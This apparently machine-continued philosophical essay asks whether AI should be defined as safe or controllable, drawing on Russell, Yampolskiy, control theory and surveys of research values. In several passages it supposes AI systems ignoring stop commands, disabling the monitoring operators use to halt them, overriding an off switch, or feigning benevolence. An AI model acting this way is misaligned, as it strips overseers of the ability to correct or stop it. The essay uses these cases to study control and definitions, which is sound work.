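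Russell has a reason to think that safety and usefulness go together. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven for the children's dinner. He argued that one or two such incidents would stop people buying household robots, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to teach the robots human values. This is plausible for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, but less plausible for harms to other people.

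A hydrogen bomb is designed to release its energy all at once, and nobody denies that it uses fusion. But we don't call it a reactor, and part of the reason seems to be that a reactor releases energy in a controlled way. Someone who holds that unsafe machines aren't AI could therefore argue that the term "AI" should imply control, as "reactor" does and "fusion" doesn't.

Comparing a reactor with a bomb supports the membership claim better than the bridge does, but doesn't fully support it. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and people still call it a reactor. Its designers meant operators to control it, and for a time they did. A bomb that explodes does what its designers intended. The two therefore differ in purpose and design. A definition of AI on this model would cover every machine that its makers meant people to control, including those that escaped control. It would exclude only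 machines deliberately built to be uncontrollable.

### Malfunction and the word "good"

The philosophers of technology Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers describe technical artefacts as having a dual nature. A screwdriver has a physical structure, which a physicist could describe completely without mentioning screws, and a function, which depends on what people intend to do with it. They think a theory of artefacts should explain how an artefact can fail to perform its function.

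The usual explanation is that a thing's function is what it is for, even if it can't do it. A jammed lock is malfunctioning, but it is still a lock. Something that was never a lock can't malfunction as one, even if it is equally useless for securing a door. Likewise, if uncontrollable machines weren't AI, no AI could malfunction by becoming uncontrollable, yet that is the accident many engineers most want to prevent.

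To count as AI, a program may still need to do some of what its makers intended. The philosopher Amie Thomasson argues that people make a thing of a certain kind only if their intention to make one largely succeeds. Someone who tries to build a bridge but merely drops stones in a river hasn't built a bridge. By this standard, a program meant to solve problems might not be AI if it prints only gibberish. But a program that solves nearly everything and keeps running when someone presses its off switch does most of what its makers intended. To exclude it, we would have to assume that control was the essential part of their intention, which is what the membership claim was supposed to establish.

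Peter Geach's paper "Good and Evil" (1956) distinguishes adjectives like "red" from adjectives like "big". A red car is red and is a car, and someone who knew nothing about cars could confirm the colour. But a big flea is an animal without being a big animal, so we have to know what "big" is applied to. Geach called adjectives like "big" attributive and argued that "good" is one of them. If he is right, we need to know what AI is before we can tell whether a machine is good AI. This fits the quality claim, because we classify a machine as AI before we evaluate it.

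It also creates a difficulty for Russell. Bridges have a fairly definite job, so we know roughly what a good one is. "AI" covers chess programs, spam filters and missile guidance systems, and a good missile guidance system hits its target. Russell can propose that all of them should also be good for humanity, but he has to argue for that standard, because it isn't already part of what "AI" means.

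Geach noticed that what is true of things of some kind may not be true of bad ones, which helps the other side. Food supports life, for example, but bad food may not, and people call forged notes "bad money" although they aren't money. Calling a machine "bad AI" therefore doesn't prove that it is AI, because that depends on what sort of category AI is.

Maarten Franssen explains normative judgments about artefacts by the reasons people have for using them. On his account, to call a bridge bad is roughly to say that its features give someone who wants to cross a reason not to use it. This explains why a bad bridge is still a bridge, since the judgment is about what to do with it. But the account doesn't cover all of AI safety. A fraudster has good reason to keep using a program that writes convincing fraudulent e-mails. Its victims object to it on moral grounds that have little to do with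 how well it works.

### Drugs and banknotes

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before manufacturers began withdrawing it in late 1961. Doctors now prescribe it, under strict precautions, for a bone marrow cancer. It has been a drug throughout. If drugs had to be safe by definition, thalidomide would have stopped being a drug and later become one again, although the molecule stayed the same. Drug law also defines what counts as a drug separately from the duty to show that it is safe.

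A sugar pill sold as an antibiotic contains nothing harmful, but it isn't an antibiotic, whereas thalidomide is still a drug despite its terrible record. A patient who needs a real antibiotic could die if she takes the sugar pill instead, so the label matters, and it needs to state what the pill contains.

A forged banknote isn't money, which makes it look like a more promising example for the membership claim, but the reason is who issued it, not how well it works. A skilled forger's notes may buy groceries for years without being money, while a genuine note with a printing error is still money. If AI were like money, a machine would count as AI only once some authority had approved it. Governments could create such a status and call it "licensed AI", but a licence would record the authority's decision, not the machine's safety. An authority might license a dangerous machine by mistake or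 never examine a safe one.

### A model that stops obeying

The hardest case for the membership claim may be a machine that changes. Suppose a company runs a model that stops whenever an authorised person tells it to. The company then installs an update meant to make the model more persistent on long tasks. Afterwards, the model ignores one stop command in every 10,000, but its scores in mathematics and programming are unchanged.

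On the membership reading, AI has to be reliably controllable, so the model may have stopped being AI overnight and would become AI again if the company reversed the update. This is consistent, since a driving licence can also expire at midnight without any change in the driver. But engineers investigating the fault would want to say that the same AI had started to behave differently, and on this reading they couldn't. On the quality reading, the model is still AI, but worse AI than it was the day before.

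It would also be hard to notice. A tester who sent 1,000 stop commands would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.9999^1000 is roughly 0.905. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would need to send about 30,000. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the tests resemble real use. If the model ignored commands only near the end of very long tasks, she could send a million commands during short tasks and see no failures.

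A proof might be more reliable than testing. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, could never change its goal of increasing the score, because it can act only inside the game. The proof would be harder for a machine that could reach the mechanism that reports its score. For a program that could rewrite itself into any other program, he pointed to Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He left open how much this matters in practice, since a real system would base each new version on the old one and on its experience.

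Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, respond to this kind of case without redefining AI. They want machines to have human-friendly values that they "provably retain" while improving themselves, and they warn that a superintelligence might succeed in appearing benevolent when it isn't. But they define intelligence by capability, following Legg and Hutter, and assign safety to a new engineering discipline. In their terms, the updated model would still be AI, but its makers would have failed to engineer it properly.

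Russell doesn't seem to apply a safety condition when he describes what counts as AI. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that it is "surprisingly difficult" to draw a line between software that is AI and software that isn't, and that the field studies agents, which act on what they have perceived. The updated model still fits that description.

### Proofs and contracts

Some kinds do exclude failures, and they give defenders of the membership claim better examples than bridges. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published what he took to be a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. We now say that Kempe had no proof, rather than a bad one. Similarly, an agreement to commit murder for money is void, so in law it was never a contract.

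These examples answer some of the objections to the membership claim. Everyone called Kempe's argument a proof when it wasn't one, so calling unsafe machines "AI" doesn't show that they are AI. It also doesn't matter much that a failure can be hard to detect, because Kempe's argument wasn't a proof even during the eleven years before anyone found the error.

Mathematicians also have a good reason not to count failed proofs as proofs. When they call something a proof, they tell their colleagues they can rely on the result without checking it again. A defender of the narrower concept of AI might want the term to give the same assurance to a hospital deciding whether to trust a machine. That would be a real gain, of the kind Carnap's method requires.

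But an uncontrollable machine keeps all of its abilities, whereas a failed proof or a void contract loses the power that made it important. Kempe's argument could no longer establish the theorem once Heawood had found the mistake, although later mathematicians used some of its ideas. A void contract cannot bind anyone. The machine's abilities make it dangerous, so people have much more need of a word that still applies to it.

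The definition of a contract also excludes fewer failures than the example suggests. An agreement may be void because of a defect in how the parties made it, but a contract that one party breaks is still a contract, which is why the other party can sue. The updated model is more like a broken contract than a void one, because it was an AI under its owners' control before it failed to do what it was supposed to do.

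An adjective is usually enough to tell people whether they can rely on a machine. An aircraft that isn't airworthy is still an aircraft, but its owner mustn't fly it. The label "controllable AI" could give a hospital the same assurance as a narrower definition of "AI", provided somebody had checked that the system was controllable.

The narrower meaning could also make people complacent. In an e-mail published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the worry about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, writing that a system which pursues only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit I", meaning not intelligent. His reason, given in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, is that the ability to satisfy conflicting goals is not "an add-on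 to intelligence" that engineers might forget to install.

This fits badly with the rest of the essay, in which Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence". By that definition, a machine with one goal can be highly intelligent. A machine could also be excellent at balancing conflicting goals, such as speed and cost, and give no weight to whether anybody gets hurt. Calling the paperclip machine unintelligent also wouldn't make it any easier to stop.

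Pinker has a better argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligence". He says that nobody would build a machine with one goal and no regard for the consequences, since even his food processor has a safety guard. Russell agrees that good engineering includes safeguards, but for him this is a reason for researchers to work much harder on them. They disagree largely about whether engineers will know how to build the safeguards in time. Engineers already know how to make a food processor safe, but Russell told Ford that researchers were "just scratching the surface" of controlling AI.

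## Whether "safe" and "controllable" can serve as criteria

If controllability were part of the definition of AI, someone would have to be able to check whether a machine has it. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design autopilots and thermostats, has an exact definition of controllability and a simple test for it, but this isn't quite the property that people worried about AI have in mind.

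### Controllability in control theory

In control theory, a system is controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Many simple systems change from one step to the next by a linear rule:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x is the state and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the system changes without any input, and B describes how the input affects it. The engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that a system whose state contains n numbers is controllable exactly when the matrix

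[B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions. B is the direction in which an input pushes the state at once, AB is the direction of the same push one step later, and so on. If these directions span the whole space of states, some combination of pushes can reach any point in it.

Suppose a trolley's state is its position and speed. Each second, its position increases by its current speed, and its motor adds u to the speed. B is (0, 1) because the motor at first changes only the speed. AB is (1, 1) because a second later the extra speed has changed the position too. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the trolley is controllable. To move it five metres from rest and stop it there, the driver sets u to +5 and then to -5.

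Now suppose one dial heats two identical rooms, and each room loses a tenth of its extra warmth every hour. B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These vectors point in the same direction, so the rank is only 1. If the rooms start at the same temperature, no setting of the dial can make one warmer than the other.

### Why the test doesn't measure human control

A machine can pass a test like Kalman's even if nobody has useful control over it. An engineer with access to a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, can set each of them to any value. In that sense she can put the model into any state, but she doesn't know which state would make it trustworthy. The rank condition establishes that suitable inputs exist. They are easy to work out for the trolley, but nobody knows how to find them for the model.

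People also need to know what state a system is in. Control theorists call a system observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. A trolley with a speedometer but no windows is controllable but not observable, because a driver who doesn't know where it started can't tell where it is. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) state in *Impossibility Results in AI* that controlling a system's inner state is impossible without observability. The trolley is a counterexample under control theory's definitions, but the claim is nearly true in practice, because the driver wouldn't know when to brake.

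The test is also too strict, because it requires that people can steer a system into every possible state, including harmful ones. A car's passengers, for example, would have to be able to steer it into a river. A language model would pass only if users could prompt it into any behaviour, including explaining how to make a pathogen. Developers try hard to prevent this, and the more they succeed, the less controllable the model becomes in this sense.

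Human control is usually more modest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a political party or a school teacher can be "in control", and draws on management studies as well as control theory. A teacher can get her pupils to stop talking even though she can't put them into every possible state. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own definition is closer to this, since it says that one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the states it wants. They add that such control isn't enough for safety, because people often want unsafe things.

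### Four ways to stop a car

Even the modest kind of control comes in several forms. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates four of them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
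- Aligned control: the car guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes that she would benefit from a workout.

A definition that said only "controllable" would leave open which of these cars qualified. Explicit control fits the word best, but stopping on a highway could kill the passenger. Aligned control seems more sensible, but it depends on the car guessing correctly why she wants to stop. If she had seen smoke coming from the engine, driving on to the rest stop would be the worst of the four responses. Under delegated control, Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. Much the same is true of the robot in the off-switch example that overrides a toddler, even if it has good reasons.

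Researchers who write about controlling AI don't agree on what control means either. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published statements of the control problem and related ideas. Some require machines of any intelligence to remain "strictly under human control", while others require only that an AI do "the right thing". The machine that ran a country's hospitals superbly but refused to be switched off certainly fails the first requirement, though it might satisfy the second.

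### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy condenses these statements into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He observes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend much effort on it, but nobody has shown that this one is. He argues that it is unsolvable, and that none of the four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and control.

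He uses a paradox to argue that explicit control cannot be complete. Suppose someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order, so either way an order goes unfulfilled.

Delegated control fails because people have handed over the decisions, and Yampolskiy thinks it would also be unsafe. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that these would be the wishes of a greatly changed humanity, which might conclude that nobody should have children. People alive today might reject those wishes, and the machine would then have to overrule or remake those people.

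Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes. Each trades some safety for control, or some control for safety, and guarantees neither. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He adds that malicious users make the problem worse, because a machine that obeys them is dangerous, while one that refuses them also leaves the rest of us less free to use it as we see fit.

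Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats that the best we can hope for is "safer AI", not "100% safe AI", and he considers safer AI insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a later version of the argument, in which he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that AI systems will keep learning, changing themselves and meeting hostile people, and that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. A guarantee of safety would therefore require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that formal verification can't provide that certainty, partly because a program that modifies itself could store some of its code elsewhere.

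### If advanced AI were impossible by definition

Suppose that Yampolskiy is right and that the definition of AI requires full controllability:

1. Anything that is AI is fully controllable.
2. No machine far more intelligent than people is fully controllable.
3. Therefore, no machine far more intelligent than people is AI.

"Superintelligent AI is impossible" would then be true, even if such a machine were running every port and power station in the world. The conclusion concerns only what we may call the machine and gives no reason to think that nobody will build it, though someone who read it in a newspaper might reasonably be reassured.

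If AI had to be controllable by definition, Yampolskiy's thesis that people can't fully control advanced AI would be a contradiction. This is awkward for those who hold that an unsafe machine is not AI, since they presumably want his warning to be heard.

The definition would also classify existing programs strangely, counting a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe as AI but excluding any assistant that can receive the order "Disobey!" Yampolskiy describes the tic-tac-toe program as "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", because engineers can check every line of its code.

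### How much the argument proves

The paradox proves very little about danger. A car that received the order "Disobey!" could reply that it doesn't understand, wait, and stop when the passenger next told it to, and she would have lost nothing she wanted. If nothing could carry out an order, the order is defective. We don't say that a sergeant has lost control of a platoon because the soldiers can't follow a contradictory command.

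Yampolskiy later accepted much of this. In a survey, he and Brcic mark the proof as holding only "under degenerate conditions" and explain that it covers only explicit control. By the same reasoning, nobody can fully control another person, or even themselves. They call this counter-intuitive, leave the status of the other three kinds of control open, and ask for more research on them. The claim that people can't switch off an intelligent agent matters more for a definition, and they list it as unproven except under limited assumptions.

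Other mathematical results seem more threatening. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a law of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which suggests that a controlling system must be at least as expressive as the system it controls. Suppose a machine can cause eight different disturbances and its operators have two possible responses. If the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, the operators can't reduce the number of outcomes below 8 / 2 = 4. People would have far too few responses to control a superintelligence.

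But a working off switch leads to the same outcome, a machine that is off, whatever the machine was doing before. This doesn't fit the assumption, because one response is enough for all eight disturbances. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out people stopping a machine much cleverer than they are, although it gives them reason to doubt that they can direct everything it does. Whether the switch would work against a machine that tried to disable it is a separate question, which the Singapore document treats as an open research problem. Its suggestions include using AI systems that don't pursue goals to monitor and block the actions of those that do.

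The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong, because keeping control for a long time doesn't require zero risk. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, people would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. If the chance started at 1% and halved each year, they would have about a 98% chance of keeping it forever. A small risk that never shrinks is therefore a serious problem, which supports Yampolskiy's concern. He expects the risk not to shrink because the machines will keep changing, but this is a forecast, and better engineering could prove it wrong.

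Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, makes the related point that anyone who says a friendly superintelligence is impossible is making a claim about every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. He still allows that people may well fail to solve the practical problem in time.

The argument shows that a definition of AI shouldn't require *full* control, but not that control is hopeless. Yampolskiy himself thinks that people could give up some capability to keep some control, and that the resulting system "can still be very beneficial" with only limited risk. Most supporters of a normative definition would want to call such a system AI.

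### Writing down a threshold

A definition that required *enough* control would have to be much more specific. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) covers whether an operator can halt a system, modify it and update its goals while it is in use, and whether the system cooperates when an intervention conflicts with its goals. A usable clause might read: "An authorised operator can halt the system within five seconds in at least 99,999 out of 100,000 attempts, including when this stops it from finishing its task."

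Engineers could apply that clause to a particular installation. *Position* (2026) recommends equipment that would help a system satisfy it, such as gates that check each action before it takes effect, monitors that watch the system run, and records for inspectors to examine afterwards. The paper argues that controllability is separate from alignment, the tendency of a system to act on the intended values. Alignment makes dangerous behaviour less likely, and controllability gives society a last line of defence when such behaviour still occurs. The paper also concedes that more control can make a useful system brittle, introduce new ways to fail, and raise the question of who has authority to interrupt.

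The question of who should have control would alone be difficult to settle in a definition. A passenger may tell a self-driving car to stop when a police officer is waving it on and its manufacturer has ordered it back to the depot. People could agree that the car is AI without agreeing on whose order it should follow.

It is also unclear what exactly would have to be controllable. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could take a program with proven safety features, remove them, and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. The original would be no less controllable, but controllability can depend as much on who runs a system and how they have changed it as on its design. A company with trained staff might be able to halt its copy of a model, while a hobbyist running a modified copy might not. If the definition required controllability, whether a model counted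 as AI would depend on which copy was meant, and could change when the staff running that copy changed.

A system that everyone calls AI could also fail a criterion of safety or controllability. Suppose a company's software agents disabled the monitoring that its operators use to decide when to halt them. The agents would no longer meet the criterion, but the engineers who investigated would still call them AI.

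### Safety depends on the setting

Safety is even harder to assign to a machine alone. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) cites decades of research on critical systems, such as those in aviation, which found that safety is an emergent property. The engineers Nancy Leveson and Joel Moses write that such properties "arise from the interactions among the system components". The components include operators, working procedures and infrastructure as well as software. On this view, engineers make a system safe by limiting how its parts can behave and interact, and accidents happen when those limits are inadequate or nobody enforces them.

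Suppose a model reads handwritten prescriptions and gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. A hospital uses it for 500 prescriptions a day, and a pharmacist checks each one and catches 99 out of 100 errors. A wrong dose then reaches a patient about once in 200 days. If the hospital dismisses the pharmacist, a wrong dose reaches a patient about once every two days. An archive that used the same model to read old letters would have the same error rate, but the errors would not injure anyone.

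The parts can also affect one another. Because the model is nearly always right, the pharmacist may start to trust it and check less carefully. If she catches only half of the errors, a wrong dose reaches a patient every four days. The model and the hospital's rules haven't changed, and an engineer who tested the model alone would find no new fault.

If safety were part of the definition, the same model might count as AI in the archive but not in the hospital, and it might gradually stop counting as AI as the pharmacist became bored. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention a smaller cause of harm, a translation mistake in a manual that leads people to misuse a system. They set such cases aside as external to the system, which is sensible for a survey of AI design, but these cases would be hard to set aside under a definition that used the everyday meaning of "safe".

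A defender could reply that a thing can have a property even if that property depends on circumstances. Glass is fragile even when it is wrapped in wool, because "fragile" means that it would break under ordinary handling. Similarly, we could call a model safe if it would rarely cause serious harm in its intended use. This works fairly well for a system with one job, like the prescription reader, but less well for a language model that people use to write poems, manage servers and ask about chest pain, because it has no single ordinary use to test.

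Some of what makes a system dangerous is internal to it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list characteristics such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, whether people can interpret its goals, and whether it tends to modify itself. These are useful to know when deciding where to use a system, but they are only reasons to expect more or less danger. A system with a worrying profile can be harmless in a setting where it has little to do. Even a system that can only produce text can still be dangerous, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an "automated philosopher" that could give its reader convincing arguments for suicide.

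### When there is no standard to learn

Even in a fixed setting, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics can't settle this, and they distinguish two reasons why a machine might lack a standard for how to behave. In normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the machine hasn't learned it yet, while in normative indeterminacy, the people concerned haven't agreed on a standard for it to learn.

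Suppose a city allows delivery robots on its pavements for the first time, and there is no rule about how close a robot may pass to someone in a wheelchair. If local people already had a settled view, a robot could infer it from their behaviour, roughly as Russell proposes. But wheelchair users, shopkeepers and the delivery company may want different things if nobody has ever shared a pavement with such robots, and somebody then has to work out a rule. Dobbe and colleagues think developers should give all of these people a way to object, and should treat their objections as evidence that the design is unsatisfactory.

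This is a strong objection to putting "safe" in a definition meant to apply everywhere, because two cities might reasonably choose different distances, and the same robot would then be AI in one but not the other. It is a weaker objection to safety standards, since each city can write its own rule for robots, change it after complaints and enforce it without reconsidering what a robot is.

### Russell's red lines

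In his 2024 talk, Russell conceded for a similar reason that "safe" is too general to define. What counts as safe depends on context and culture, so the line between safe and unsafe behaviour is very fuzzy. He proposed starting instead with obviously unsafe behaviour. His examples of red lines were AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computer systems, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons.

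Russell wants such lines to be clear enough for a computer to detect violations automatically, and easy to defend in public, because he expects companies to lobby against them. Developers would have to prove in advance that their system won't cross a line, much as makers of medicines and aircraft must provide evidence before selling them. As a backup, each system would have a detector that nobody can remove and a switch that shuts the system down after a violation. Russell would also like computers to refuse any software that doesn't carry a proof that it is safe. This technique, called proof-carrying code, was developed in the 1990s. The hardware checks the proof itself, so no certifying authority is needed.

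Prohibitions like these are far easier to apply than a general demand for safety, but they still depend on context. A security firm may use an AI system to break into its own network, which is the same behaviour as an attack but with permission. The same explanation of how a virus spreads might help a doctor or a terrorist, and no proof about the software could establish who is reading the explanation. The rule against copying is perhaps best suited to automatic checking, since a computer can detect a program that writes itself to another machine, but it would still need a record of who had given permission.

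A system could also respect every red line and still be unsafe. The prescription reader doesn't copy itself, attack networks or help terrorists, but without the pharmacist it would poison someone every other day. Russell offers the red lines as a minimum, so this doesn't count against them as rules, but replacing "safe" with them in a definition of AI would change what the definition requires.

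## How definitions affect what researchers work on

Russell's argument for redefining AI depends on the premise that researchers tend to build whatever their field's definition describes. Wang similarly argued in 2019 that a definition of AI gives the field its objective. Safety wasn't his main concern, but if he is right, including safety in the definition might lead more researchers to work on it.

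Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition of AI from a working definition. The dictionary definition reports what AI researchers have been doing, which helps a journal editor decide whether a submission belongs in the journal. A working definition states what a research team is trying to build. Wang sorts working definitions by what they ask a machine to share with the human mind:

- Structure: researchers simulate the brain.
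- Behaviour: they build machines that act like people, for example in conversation.
- Capability: they solve hard practical problems by whatever method works.
- Function: they study reasoning, learning, planning and perception separately, as most textbooks do.
- Principle: they look for a general rule of rational behaviour.

Wang argues that pursuing different definitions of AI leads to different results. An exact simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, since behaviour also depends on having a body and a history. A program that checks every possibility can solve a puzzle, but most people wouldn't call its method intelligent. A team that tries to satisfy several definitions at once may find that they require incompatible designs.

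### A definition and the program built on it

Wang's own definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is one of those based on principle. A system that works under these conditions has limited speed and memory, faces deadlines, and must accept tasks its designers didn't foresee. A program that sorts lists isn't intelligent under this definition, however fast it is, because it already has a complete procedure and enough time to run it. A system adapts when it uses past experience to prepare for the future, even if the future turns out differently and the preparation makes things worse.

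This definition led to NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang assumes that an intelligent system will often lack a ready-made method for its task, so he designed NARS to combine a fixed set of general inference rules differently for each problem. It rates its beliefs by how much evidence supports them and divides its time among many tasks according to their priority. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may give different answers because its memory and other tasks have changed.

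The designs of AIXI and NARS differ largely because the definitions of intelligence behind them differ. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure, has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter thought it would be superfluous or wrong to add resource limits to the definition of intelligence, so AIXI doesn't need the parts of NARS that manage scarce time.

NARS is a clear example of a definition guiding a research programme, but whether the definition came first is less clear. Wang recalls starting from a vague feeling that traditional computer systems and human minds work on different principles. That feeling could have produced both the definition and NARS. Wang could also choose his own definition and build a system to match, whereas a field has thousands of researchers, employers and funders who want different things.

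### Whether the claim holds for safety

Thórisson agrees with Wang that definitions affect research, and compares a working definition to a searchlight that should pick out the key aspects of something nobody yet understands. If the definition misses an essential aspect, researchers may study something else without noticing. For example, if psychologists defined cognitive development as the difference in a person's abilities between two dates, they would compare test scores and pay too little attention to how the mind changes in between.

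A supporter of a normative definition could use Thórisson's argument to say that researchers who define AI by its abilities will measure abilities and may overlook whether anyone can control the result. But Thórisson is concerned with aspects essential to intelligence, and safety isn't one of them, since an intelligent system can be dangerous. The argument therefore works only if safety is essential to the field's aim.

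Thórisson proposes an addition that comes close to controllability. He would define intelligence as "discretionarily constrained" adaptation, meaning that the system or somebody else can add constraints at will, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or finishing before noon. A machine that couldn't work within such constraints would be very hard to direct. However, a machine may be able to respect a constraint but unwilling to, like a robot that has the skill to wash plates safely but ignores an order to be careful.

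A definition can also affect safety research without mentioning safety. Wang argues that if intelligence consists of following certain principles, there can be no superintelligence that follows fundamentally different ones beyond our understanding, and he sees no use in discussing one. Someone who accepted this would see less reason to study how to control a superintelligence. This would be a mistake, because people can understand the principles a machine follows and still be unable to stop it. For example, chess engines beat their own programmers, who know exactly how the engines search for moves.

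Wang's definition draws attention to a safety question that researchers using other definitions might miss. He distinguishes systems whose behaviour designers determine completely from systems that learn after they start to run, and argues that governments shouldn't regulate the two in the same way. Systems that learn while running acquire even their moral knowledge from experience, so testing them before release wouldn't be enough.

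Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts that a working definition can help researchers focus, but denies that research without one is misguided. He favours a "big tent" in which people with different definitions and aims work side by side. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, which would bring it closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. Stone would presumably welcome both Wang's definition and this revision, as long as researchers were not required to adopt either.

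A main worry about narrow definitions is that people will use them to dictate what counts as AI. This is a serious problem for a definition that requires AI to be safe, because it could exclude some of the research that its supporters most want. For example, safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can learn how to detect deception. Under this definition, that model wouldn't be AI, and a conference that applied the definition strictly could reject a paper about it as off topic.

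### What machine-learning papers value

If capability-based definitions steer research, we would expect papers to stress what systems can do and say little about harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found roughly this pattern in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the properties each one presented as desirable.

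Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight percent of the papers didn't mention any need or effect in society. Only one paper discussed possible negative effects, and one more mentioned that there might be some. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

These figures describe influential papers, not a random sample, and they stop in 2019. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they agreed much better about which values were most common overall. Researchers may also have cared about harms they didn't mention, because conference papers are short and authors write them to persuade reviewers. The results therefore mainly show what authors expected reviewers to reward.

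Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended this work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to build and test programs that recognise ten values from the words in a sentence. The programs were fairly accurate, although Birhane and colleagues had warned that such methods miss values expressed indirectly. Safety wasn't among the ten values, and the closest was a category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics.

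Jiang and colleagues found that papers on computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty, while papers on operating systems and computer architecture stress efficiency and performance. This counts against Wang's claim, because operating systems researchers value performance even though no definition of intelligence guides their work. AI researchers may have learned to value it from computer science in general, and might have valued it just as much under another definition of AI.

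### The growth of safety research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three major conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It uses a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
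| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

If safety papers' share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 of them instead of 999. The best-known definitions of AI and AGI remained based on capability throughout this period, so researchers evidently didn't need a new definition to start working on safety. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT showed the public how powerful the technology was. Researchers were probably responding to the systems themselves and to the money and public attention those systems attracted.

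Some of the growth may reflect a change in labels. The largest group of safety papers is on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and researchers can present such work as safety research or simply as science. Jiang and colleagues found that AI abstracts mentioned seven of the ten values more often over time, and they interpreted this as researchers learning to state their values more clearly. Safety researchers may also have learned to state theirs more clearly.

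Any such count also depends on what "AI safety" means. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, wanted to track the subject but found no accepted standard for what it includes. Its staff wrote their own definition and refined it by using it to label articles, as ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition and a much larger collection of literature, and estimated that there were about 45,000 articles on AI safety, still a small fraction of AI research.

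It is hard to say what share of AI papers should be about safety. Most papers on batteries aren't about fires, and we don't conclude from this that battery researchers neglect safety. A small share would be more worrying if the people improving AI systems never used the results of the safety papers, but these counts don't measure whether they do.

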